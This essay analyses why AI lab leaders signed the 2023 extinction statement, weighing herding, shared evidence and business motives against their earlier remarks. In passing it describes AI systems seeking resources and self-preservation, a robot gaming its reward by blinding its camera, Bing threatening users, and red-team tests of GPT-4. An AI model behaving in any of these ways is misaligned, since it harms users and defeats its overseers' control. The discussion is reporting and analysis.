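# AI company leaders' extinction warnings in 2023 and why they came together

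## The people, the terms and three possible explanations

On 30 May 2023 the chief executives of three competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies signed a public statement warning of human extinction from technology that their own companies were building. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence statement. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, but Meta's leaders had not. The CAIS *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the three chief executives first among the notable signatories.

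The three men were rivals. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and drew millions of people to chatbots. All three companies were frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models, and all three hoped to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) remarked on how odd it was that many of these leaders were "furiously racing" to build the technology faster than their competitors while arguing that it posed grave risks.

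Two months earlier, in March, they had passed up a similar chance when the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few were from the leading labs. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". As Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out, the 22-word statement he signed in May is hardly more nuanced, but it does not ask for a pause. Between March and May, the men's beliefs may have changed, or their willingness to speak, or only the text they were asked to sign.

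### Extinction, catastrophe and p(doom)

Extinction risk means the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Catastrophe is a broader term that also includes, for example, an engineered disease that kills hundreds of millions, or a lasting loss of human control with everybody still alive. Because extinction is one kind of catastrophe, a person's probability of catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and may be many times higher. Two weeks before the statement, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He was warning of a catastrophe, but it is unclear from those words whether he also meant extinction.

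The term p(doom) blurs this further. It means a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which usually includes permanent disempowerment as well as death. It began as shorthand among people who discussed AI risk online, probably in 2009, and spread widely in 2023. People use it for different outcomes. In April 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50 per cent to humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20 per cent to an AI takeover. A newspaper headline a few days later used the 50 per cent figure with the word "doom" and left out the 20. A survey of AI researchers that year asked about extinction "or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment" within a century, so its median of 5 per cent and mean of 14.4 per cent don't show what the respondents thought about extinction alone.

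A quoted p(doom) also depends on whether the question assumes that AGI arrives. Someone who gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, gives doom a 20 per cent chance if it does, and ignores doom from lesser systems could truthfully answer either 20 per cent, assuming AGI arrives, or 10 per cent overall (0.5 × 0.2). Some critics treat a quoted p(doom) mainly as a social signal that the speaker belongs among the people who take the subject seriously.

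This affects any count of who warned of what, since fewer people spoke of everyone dying than of serious harm. A leader can also seem to have escalated his warning when he only adopted someone else's wording. The signed sentence is a poor gauge of individual belief because it gives no probability or date. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he kept it short to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or remedies.

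### Common information

The three men may have been responding to common information, which is evidence that several people see at once and that moves their beliefs the same way. The obvious candidate in 2023 is the performance of new large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which each lab could study internally.

*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) calls agreement of this kind "spurious herding". If interest rates jump, many fund managers may sell shares in the same week without copying each other. In true herding, as the paper defines it, an investor would have chosen differently had she not known what others chose. For May 2023, the question is whether Hassabis would have signed without knowing that Altman and Amodei might, and whether they would have signed without knowing that he might. Nobody can run that experiment, but the dispute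 is about what it would show.

An informational cascade falls between shared evidence and imitation, because people do change their beliefs but take their evidence from one another's behaviour. Bikhchandani and Sharma give an example in which an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person gets a private hint that is right 55 per cent of the time. Angela goes first and follows her hint. Bob sees her choice but not her hint; if his own hint disagrees with her choice, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Angela and Bob both invest, Claire should invest even when her own hint is bad, because Angela's good hint offsets hers and Bob's choice is still weak evidence that the investment is good. Everyone after Claire is in the same position and also invests, so nobody can infer their private hints from their choices. The chance that such a chain settles on the wrong answer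 is 0.434, only slightly lower than the 0.45 chance that one person deciding alone gets it wrong.

The 350 signatures may therefore not represent 350 separate judgements. The model seems to fit the chief executives less well. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) note in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that people with considerable private information may remain unswayed by a cascade, and hardly anyone had more private information about frontier models than the men who ran the labs. They could also read one another's arguments, whereas Claire knows only what Angela and Bob chose.

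### Peers, as pressure and as cover

A second explanation is based on what other people in the field were saying. It has two versions, which look alike to an outside observer but imply different things about the leaders' sincerity.

Reputational herding means saying what one's peers say, whatever one's own information, because being wrong alone damages one's reputation more than being wrong together. In their classic paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein showed that managers worried about their standing in the labour market may mimic other managers and ignore substantive private information. Suppose two managers face the same investment, and neither knows whether either of them is able. An able manager gets informative signals about the project and a poor one gets noise. The first manager acts on her signal, and the second copies her even if his own signal points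 the other way, because he would look incompetent if he dissented and was wrong. If both are wrong, observers can put it down to bad luck, since two able managers would tend to receive the same misleading signal. The copying therefore also protects the first manager's reputation if she is wrong.

That last step mostly does not need able people to make the same mistakes, though it may seem to, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*. Suppose everyone starts with the same probability that the project is good, and the managers' signals are independent of each other and equally accurate for good and bad projects. If the first manager reveals a good signal and the second has a bad one, the two cancel and the second is back at the initial probability. When that is even slightly above one half, the project is still more likely to be good, so a manager who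 wants to look perceptive acts as if his signal had been good. Only at exactly one half is he indifferent, and only then are shared errors needed to make him follow the first manager. Proof that the labs had done independent research would therefore not rule out reputational herding, because it would be enough for opinion to have already leaned one way.

The parallel with 2023 is loose in one important respect. In the model, the investment eventually pays off or fails, and the market judges the managers by the result. Extinction would leave nobody to judge the signatories, and the fact that it hasn't happened so far is little evidence of whether the warning was reasonable. That leaves approval and disapproval in the present, which is closer to what Kuran and Sunstein call a reputational cascade, in which people endorse what looks like the dominant belief to earn approval, whatever they actually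 think. It is also unclear how much reputational herding affects famous people. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that decision makers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can survive a mistake, but acknowledges that this differs from earlier research. If the prediction is right, reputational herding fits the lesser-known signatories better than it fits Altman or Hassabis.

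Safety in numbers means voicing a belief one already holds only once enough others have voiced it. The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of this to explain why revolutions surprise everybody, the revolutionaries included. A person weighs the social reward of each public position against the discomfort of misstating what he thinks. In Kuran's notation he takes the dissenting side openly when

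F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of people he expects to dissent openly, and x, between 0 and 1, is how much he privately agrees with them. F and f are the social rewards of dissent and of conformity, each of which grows with the number of people on that side, and N is the satisfaction of speaking one's mind. Each person therefore joins in once open dissent reaches a certain threshold, which is lower the more he privately agrees. One person's dissent can then bring the total up to the next person's threshold. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), on the fall of the East European regimes, argues that suppressed opinion of this sort leaves open opposition "poised to grow explosively".

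If we replace the regime in the model with a convention that serious people in technology do not talk about extinction, the model matches what Hendrycks told Roose. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. His testimony is useful, but he ran the organisation that gathered the signatures, so he had reason to see it that way. He also did not say in the article which leaders he meant.

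In reputational herding, a speaker may repeat a belief he does not hold, while in safety in numbers he voices one he already held. On the day of signing, the two look the same. Earlier private or little-noticed remarks can help distinguish them, but Kuran warns that once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, almost any writer can arrange them into a story in which it was bound to happen. Writers can do the same with old quotations about AI risk.

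### Company interest

The third explanation is that the warnings were good for business. Warning that a product could cause human extinction implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. The Los Angeles Times published *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) on the day of the statement, and its full headline raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy.

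Regulatory capture is a different mechanism, in which rules are shaped to favour the companies they are meant to restrain. Altman had expressed support for requiring makers of large, cutting-edge models to register for a government licence. Established labs can pay for lawyers and tests that a start-up may not be able to afford. In the statement they signed, the leaders did not ask for a six-month pause, which, by contrast, would have stopped their own work.

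But a company that tells the public its work might kill everyone can hardly count on getting only the rules it likes. Meta's absence is also evidence against the marketing version, since Meta had as much to gain from seeming powerful, yet its leaders did not join the warnings. It is weaker evidence against the capture version, because Meta shared model weights with outside researchers and had more to fear from licences. Alternatively, Meta's leaders may not have believed the warning. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, was a well-known sceptic.

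People can gain from a warning and still mean it. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people in business, government or non-profits who draw attention to a problem to advance an agenda, and they add that these people may have any mix of selfish and altruistic motives. One of their examples is corporations that publicise huge damages awards to win changes in liability law, and Kuran and Sunstein do not claim that the corporations' worries are unjustified. CAIS openly ran a campaign of this kind. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it said it hoped to move extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can voice in public without seeming extreme.

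### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Do private beliefs move? | More said in groups than alone? | Policies that accompany the warnings | When the political climate turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common information | Yes, soon after the new evidence | No, people also speak up separately | Some that cost the speaker's own company | Warnings continue until the evidence changes |
| Reputational herding | Not necessarily | Yes, in borrowed wording | Whatever peers already endorse | Warnings fade together |
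| Safety in numbers | No, the belief came earlier | Yes at first, then alone as well | Those the speaker already favoured in private | Many go quiet; the most convinced hold out |
| Company interest | No | Either, as it suits the company | Rules that weigh more on rivals | Warnings give way to whatever now helps |

The last column may be the most telling, because speaking out becomes riskier when the climate of opinion changes. Kuran's model implies that people with the strongest private views hold out longest when opinion turns against them, and he points to supporters of the Shah of Iran who stood by him at great risk even after his fall. The column on policies is harder to interpret than it looks, because a chief executive who sincerely fears extinction may still refuse to slow down alone, believing that a less careful rival would take the lead. To an outsider, his conduct would resemble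 that of someone who has no such fear and wants to win the market.

Bikhchandani and Sharma are pessimistic about separating such causes even in finance, where every trade is recorded. They advise first accounting for everything that public information can explain, then looking for imitation in what remains. For the labs, that means comparing the dates of new models and new warnings before concluding anything from the clustering of the warnings.

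The explanations are also compatible. Kuran and Sunstein expect informational and reputational motives to reinforce each other, and a public warning can stem from a belief based on evidence, be timed to follow peers, and propose a remedy that reflects the company's position. The mixture can also vary by person. One chief executive may have held the belief for a decade and waited for others to speak, while another may have formed it because of that spring's models, and the policy staff of both may have noticed that licences would benefit their companies.

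## What lab leaders said about extinction before ChatGPT, 2011 to 2022

There is some evidence that the three chief executives believed AI could kill everyone before the new models of 2023 appeared, but it varies a great deal from one man to the next. Their earlier statements help show whether those models convinced them or whether they already believed it and were waiting for others to join them before speaking out. The frankest early statement from DeepMind came from Shane Legg, one of its founders, rather than from Hassabis.

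### Legg and Hassabis at DeepMind

In 2011, a year after founding DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, Legg answered emailed questions for the forum LessWrong. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, he gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. The interviewer also asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He put the chance of extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

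The question assumed that somebody had built the AI badly, so Legg's range is not an overall p(doom). Business Insider later took his line about eventual extinction to mean that DeepMind's own advances "could be what finishes off the human race", even though Legg had said in the same answer that "eventually" might mean a million years. The forum post *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider* reproduces the Business Insider passage.

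He also discussed the subject openly inside the company. He told TIME in 2023 that he often raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

Hassabis almost certainly knew his co-founder's opinions, but he may not have shared them. Press accounts have long said that DeepMind's founders made a safety or ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014. The Business Insider article was about an internal Google committee for discussing fears about AI's power, so some such body probably existed. But the article doesn't establish who asked for the committee, or whether its agenda included extinction rather than, say, surveillance or weapons. Even if the claim about the sale is true, it is weak evidence of what Hassabis believed about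 extinction.

### The open letter of January 2015

DeepMind's founders signed an open letter on AI in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which also wrote the 2023 pause letter, drafted the 2015 letter for AI researchers, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and published it on 12 January. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the more than 150 initial signatories.

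The four-paragraph letter calls for research on how to get the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction, but the attached research agenda cites Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, who worried that people could one day lose control of superintelligent systems and that such systems "would threaten humanity".

The 2015 letter was deliberately mild. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated it to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and researchers such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided media coverage was maligning their field. Another signatory, Bart Selman of Cornell University, said the letter should inform the public without alarming it. It described a research programme and left the worst outcome to an attachment. Hendrycks also wanted signatures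 from people who disagreed, but in 2023 he named the worst outcome and left out the research programme. Hassabis could have signed the 2015 letter whether he feared extinction strongly or hardly at all.

### Altman's two posts

Sam Altman was far blunter in two posts on his blog in early 2015, when he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator and before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A senator quoted the line to him in May 2023.

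Altman's argument draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he recommends in the post. A machine could kill people without hating them. Developers give a program something to optimise, and programs often achieve it in ways nobody predicted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including those people are using, and a machine that sought to preserve itself might do better without people around. Altman compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without ill will towards bacteria. He added that software able to improve itself might seem to progress slowly and then "go vertical", leaving little time to react.

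"Greatest threat" refers to severity as much as likelihood. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He gave no probability for extinction by machine intelligence, but he doesn't seem to have considered it remote. He wrote that surviving machine intelligence "may not be possible", and in the second post that he didn't think the happy outcome was the default.

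In the second post he asked governments to regulate AI, preferably through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain checkpoint they would have to take precautions, such as working only on computers disconnected from any network. The state would fund safety research, and the first superhuman machine would have to operate under a rule against harming humanity, though Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement such a rule. He also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Altman had no lab to protect in early 2015, although a critic worried about regulatory capture would expect a future lab chief to want roughly this kind of regulation.

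He thought this was decades away, though he noted that neural networks had already done better than he expected at captioning photographs and playing video games. The models of 2023 could therefore have changed when he expected the danger to arrive without changing whether he believed in it.

A third early remark is harder to weigh. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023), a collection of Altman's quotations for Fortune, includes his line that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Shin calls it at least partly a joke and gives no date, though other writers usually place it in 2015. The remark would prove little on its own, but because Altman had already set out the same fear at length, it suggests that he was comfortable saying such things in front of investors and engineers.

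### Amodei and the OpenAI charter

At the end of his second post, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts, "especially Dario". Dario Amodei therefore knew the argument that AI could cause extinction in detail by early 2015 and had put some effort into it, though he may not have agreed with it.

Amodei was much more cautious in what he published under his own name. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he and five co-authors released in June 2016 while he was at Google, is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or switch off its own camera to avoid seeing any mess. The paper sorts such failures into five research problems, including side effects, the gaming of rewards and behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings. Amodei and his co-authors mention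 superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, but argue that researchers need not invoke such extreme scenarios and that doing so can make the discussion needlessly speculative.

That was a choice of emphasis, and it doesn't show what they thought about extinction. A robot that blinds itself to collect a reward has the same basic fault as Altman's machine, on a smaller scale. Someone who feared extinction and wanted sceptical engineers to work on the problem might have written this paper, but so might someone who thought talk of extinction was a distraction.

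Amodei then joined OpenAI, which published its charter in April 2018. In passages quoted in a later court filing (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI stated its mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and said it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI turns out. It also warned in the charter of a competitive race that leaves no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. This promise makes little sense unless its drafters thought AGI could go very badly, though the charter does not mention extinction.

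Altman had written on his own blog about the death of every human, but three years later his organisation wrote about benefits. Legg's answers to a forum were likewise blunter than the letter he and his DeepMind co-founders signed. Before 2023, then, these men were blunter on their own than in joint statements, which is the opposite of what one would expect from reputational herding.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

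Legg told TIME that "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers" when he talked about AGI and its risks. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, "thought I was pretty crazy" to expect human-level AI by about 2028. They doubted his date, not the risk of extinction, but people give little weight to warnings about a machine that nobody expects for a century. Legg was also speaking after both men had come round to his view, and people tend to remember their years as outsiders fondly. His 2011 interview is better evidence because it dates from the time. In it, he predicted that serious study of AGI risks would "remain fringe" until people believed that human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes.

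The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book on OpenAI, describes a similar climate. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she recalls that when OpenAI took up AGI as its mission, scientists looked down on the term, and the company attracted a small group of believers. Science fiction was part of the problem, and Altman had to tell his readers that a dangerous machine need not be the "inherently evil sci-fi version".

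Legg had another reason for caution. In 2011 he thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he feared that companies or governments might start an arms race if they began to "secretly panic".

There is less evidence that speaking plainly lost anybody money or staff. Some of Legg's applicants may have walked away, but he was using the subject to screen them and presumably didn't mind. Altman published his posts and within the year had recruited a team of researchers and secured a $1 billion pledge from Musk, although OpenAI maintains that Musk never came close to paying it in full. Sounding eccentric probably did less harm to an investor than to a scientist, who needed the respect of other scientists. If so, Hassabis and Amodei are more likely than Altman to have waited until others would speak out too.

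### Was Altman's fear meant for Musk?

Altman's success with Musk is also the basis for the main charge that he was insincere. By 2015 Musk was rich and well known for his fear of AI. In a federal complaint of August 2024, Musk's lawyers wrote that Altman had "feigned altruism" and pretended to share Musk's concerns to get free start-up capital and help recruiting top scientists (reproduced in HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme*).

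Musk had told the story differently five months earlier. In his first suit, he said Altman had approached him in 2015 out of shared concerns about the risks of AI (Michigan Public, 2024). The August suit alleged fraud (Legaltech Monitor, *Elon Musk sues OpenAI, Sam Altman on fraud and breach of contract*, 2024). A fraud claim requires deception, so the new account of Altman's motives also suited the new claim.

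The timing is at least consistent with Altman trying to win Musk over. Musk's lawyers say Altman approached him in early March 2015 for help with an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, that somebody other than Google should do it first, and that they might start a "Manhattan Project" for it. On 24 June he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". The pitch suited Musk well, since he had tried to prevent Google from buying DeepMind.

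OpenAI denied the allegation of feigned altruism but admitted that Altman and Musk had prepared a letter to the government about regulation. Its lawyers also accused Musk of calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI to give his own AI company an advantage, only days after he incorporated it.

The blog posts seem a roundabout way to win over Musk, whom Altman could simply email. They contain a detailed programme of regulation, and Altman had tried the drafts out on people who knew the subject well. They may resemble Musk's views because both men admired Bostrom's book, which had come out the year before. But publishing the posts required little of Altman, so they are weak evidence that he was sincere. The emails were more clearly meant to persuade, though Altman may have chosen arguments to suit a donor and still believed them.

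Hao argues, more subtly than Musk, that Altman could not match Google's money and so chose a non-profit with a compelling mission to attract talent and goodwill. She points to a 2013 blog post in which he quoted the saying that "the most successful people build religions" and concluded that the best way to do so was to build a company. If she is right, Altman understood early that a mission could help with recruitment. Her evidence is about OpenAI's mission and legal form, and doesn't directly show whether he meant what he wrote about extinction.

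Two of Sam Altman's co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were unsure what drove him. During the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI's structure, they emailed him to ask, "Is AGI your primary motivation?", and how it related to his political goals. Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with the message at the trial in Oakland in May 2026, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. The cross-examination opened with a question about whether he was completely trustworthy, and he answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk was the one who had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported.

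The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the defence had argued Musk knew of the plans for a for-profit arm and sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal. The judge had also limited testimony about extinction, according to *Judge cuts off Musk’s AI doomsday talk as his testimony ends* (2026). The verdict is therefore very weak evidence about what Altman feared in 2015.

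### How far back each belief goes

Altman publicly expressed a fear of extinction from AI eight years before the models of 2023, and Legg did so twelve years before them. If Altman was insincere, he began before he had an AI company to promote, so marketing ChatGPT is a poor explanation for why he first expressed the fear, though it could explain why he did so again.

The record before 2021 shows that Amodei knew the argument well and had worked for years on related technical faults, but it contains little about how likely he thought catastrophe was. The evidence is thinnest for Hassabis, whose early position has to be pieced together from a colleague's interview, a mild letter and an unconfirmed condition of sale. Both may have been as worried as Legg. But for Amodei and Hassabis, the claim that all three chief executives were only saying publicly in 2023 what they had long believed rests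 mostly on the views of people around them.

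## New models and first warnings, November 2022 to April 2023

On 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two of the three chief executives warned about AI in public. TIME published a profile of Hassabis in which he urged other developers to be more careful, and Altman told a venture capital audience in San Francisco that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Hassabis had given his interview in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, as his interviewer, Perrigo, recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). Altman already had GPT-4, a much stronger model that finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The public did not get GPT-4 until 14 March 2023, so to readers in January, ChatGPT must have seemed to be what had alarmed both men.

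If new evidence prompted the warnings, each leader's warning should follow the date they saw it. Leaders often saw that winter's models months before anyone outside the labs did.

### ChatGPT and Hassabis's caution

ChatGPT gained a million users within days, but the labs learned little from it about what language models could do. Altman said in January that developers had been able to use the model behind it for about ten months. He had kept urging them to build a chatbot with it, but nobody quite did. He was puzzled that people were so surprised, because he thought they could have predicted the improvement over GPT-3. Anthropic had trained a similar chatbot well before ChatGPT's release and kept it for research. DeepMind had one called Sparrow, and Hassabis was considering a limited test release in 2023.

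The labs learned from ChatGPT that a chatbot could attract a huge audience even if it invented facts and repeated social biases, so a company that held back its own chatbot now had something to lose. By late January, Microsoft was reportedly investing another $10 billion in OpenAI. ChatGPT's visible faults had little to do with extinction, but the rush to compete mattered to anyone who feared it would crowd out safety work.

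In the November interview, Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. He compared some people in his field to experimentalists who don't realise "they're holding dangerous material". TIME reported his view that AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. He was warning of catastrophe, but he does not mention extinction in the published profile.

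In the same profile, Alan Eustace, who led Google's scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, recalled that from their first conversation Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's long-term effects before anyone invented it. Hassabis said Google had been "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the acquisition. These accounts make it more likely that his concern was long-standing. However, DeepMind's published red lines are about uses such as surveillance and weapons, and he refused to say whether the rumoured ethics board existed.

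DeepMind acted less cautiously than Hassabis spoke. In early 2022 it published a paper on a model called Chinchilla. The paper showed that developers had been training many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis said the company's ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would help less scrupulous firms. DeepMind went ahead partly because, he said, "we weren't the only people to know". He also suggested that the industry might soon have to publish its findings less openly, which would make misuse harder and also protect DeepMind's research from competitors.

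In February, Demis Hassabis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT. According to a machine translation of the interview's headline, he said his "research soul" was disappointed by how inelegant the solution to language AI was (Fulterer 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). In 2025 he told Perrigo that language had gone further on its own than "maybe I would have thought possible". These remarks are fairly good evidence that language models changed his mind about what the technology could do, and the models may have made AGI seem closer to him. He did not say that they made him think the technology was more dangerous.

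### "Lights out"

Altman made his most quoted remark of the winter at an event organised by the newsletter StrictlyVC, when an audience member asked for his best and worst cases for AI. The best case was so good, he said, that "you sound like a really crazy person" talking about it. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) and other articles put the worst case in their headlines but often left out what he said next. Altman said that in the short term he was more worried about "accidental misuse", and that AI would not wake up one day and decide to be evil. He thought traditional AI safety thinkers revealed a lot about themselves when they described what AGI would be like.

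Altman's phrase "lights out for all of us" sounds like extinction, but his emphasis on misuse was new. In 2015 he had described a machine that kills people while pursuing an unrelated goal, whereas in 2023 he was thinking first of a person who gets hold of a very powerful system and mishandles it. The two risks can overlap, since someone who carelessly deploys a stolen model destroys the world only if the model itself behaves dangerously.

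He also said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety work, but added that capability work and safety work were "almost the same thing". That belief was convenient for the head of a company that builds ever more capable models, but he had some grounds for it, because the human feedback that made OpenAI's chatbots more useful also made them refuse more harmful requests. Critics replied that the weak systems of the day were not going to kill anybody, so making them smarter sooner could hardly reduce that risk.

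When the interviewer asked about GPT-4, Altman said people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", because OpenAI did not have an actual AGI. By then his staff had been testing the model for five months. He may have been managing expectations before a launch. If he meant what he said, he had seen OpenAI's most capable language model and expected it to disappoint the public, though he still believed AI might one day kill everyone. His fear was evidently about later systems, as it had been in 2015.

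### Bing and two company statements

Microsoft launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine in early February. Within days users were posting exchanges in which it insulted or threatened them. In one it insisted on the wrong year and then told the user, "You have not been a good user." It told Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4, so members of the public had used the model for about five weeks without knowing.

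Bing's behaviour was evidence about how well companies could control their AI systems. Microsoft was rich and experienced, but in its hurry to get ahead of Google it had released a chatbot whose behaviour it hadn't foreseen. A chatbot that can only produce text is far from a threat to human survival, but someone who already expected dangerous systems could reasonably ask whether companies would release those more carefully.

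While Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure people about Bing, Altman posted a series of tweets on the weekend of 18 February. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as writing that current tools "aren't very scary" but that "potentially scary ones" might not be far away. He called regulation "critical" and said institutions needed time to work out what to do. The tweets were useful to OpenAI because they shifted the worry from a product it was selling to products it had not yet built. They also match what he had said in January, before anybody was complaining about Bing.

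On 24 February OpenAI published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, but wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if those risks were existential. He argued for releasing gradually stronger systems, so that society could adapt to each before the next arrived. He also wrote that at some point, which he did not specify, it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading ones to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power they used.

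Anthropic followed on 8 March with *Core Views on AI Safety*, which described a range of cases for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, without committing to one or giving probabilities. In the optimistic cases, existing methods are largely enough. In the intermediate cases, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of research could avert it. In the pessimistic cases, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm so that the world could stop building it. The document states Anthropic's position rather than Amodei's own, but he very probably agreed with it, and it said far more about catastrophe than anything he had previously published under his own name.

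Most of the evidence Anthropic relied on predates ChatGPT. Some of its founders had worked out scaling laws from 2019 onwards. These laws describe how language models improve predictably as developers train larger ones on more data. For about three years, then, Anthropic's leaders had had their main technical reason for expecting very powerful AI. They had also trained an early version of Claude, the company's chatbot, in the spring of 2022, but released it only on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. If those results persuaded Amodei, it is unclear why his company waited until 2023 to explain itself so fully. It may have had nothing to sell before then, and little reason to introduce itself to the public.

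### What GPT-4 showed about capability

GPT-4's exam results were the strongest new public evidence of AI progress that spring. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the 90th percentile of human test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the 10th. It reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects it got 86.4 per cent right, up from 70 per cent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the exams. Where exam questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI ran the exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

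GPT-4's results were uneven. Its competitive programming rating was below the 5th percentile, it solved only 3 of 45 hard coding problems, and its English literature score fell between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. It still invented facts. The scores showed rapid improvement, but they didn't show that the model could do a lawyer's job, which involves much more than passing the bar exam.

OpenAI's staff had less reason to be surprised than the public, because they had forecast part of the result. Shortly after the training run began, they predicted how well the finished model would do from much smaller ones, with the formula

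L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word in a text. C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls as C rises, but never below c. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction of GPT-4's loss was accurate. OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on most of the problems in a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

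Anyone with access to these forecasts had good reason to expect a still larger model to be better, but could not tell which abilities would arrive when. On one reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Similarly, a forecaster cannot tell from a lower loss whether a model has dangerous skills, such as breaking into a computer.

### The tests for power-seeking

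Alongside the report, OpenAI published a system card, which described the model's risks and the measures taken against them. Starting in August 2022, the company had recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers. They found that GPT-4 could save a user several hours of research on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but they could not get it to design new biochemical substances. It could draft convincing fraudulent emails and explain some software vulnerabilities, but it was poor at writing code to exploit them. Some of these misuse risks could contribute to a catastrophe.

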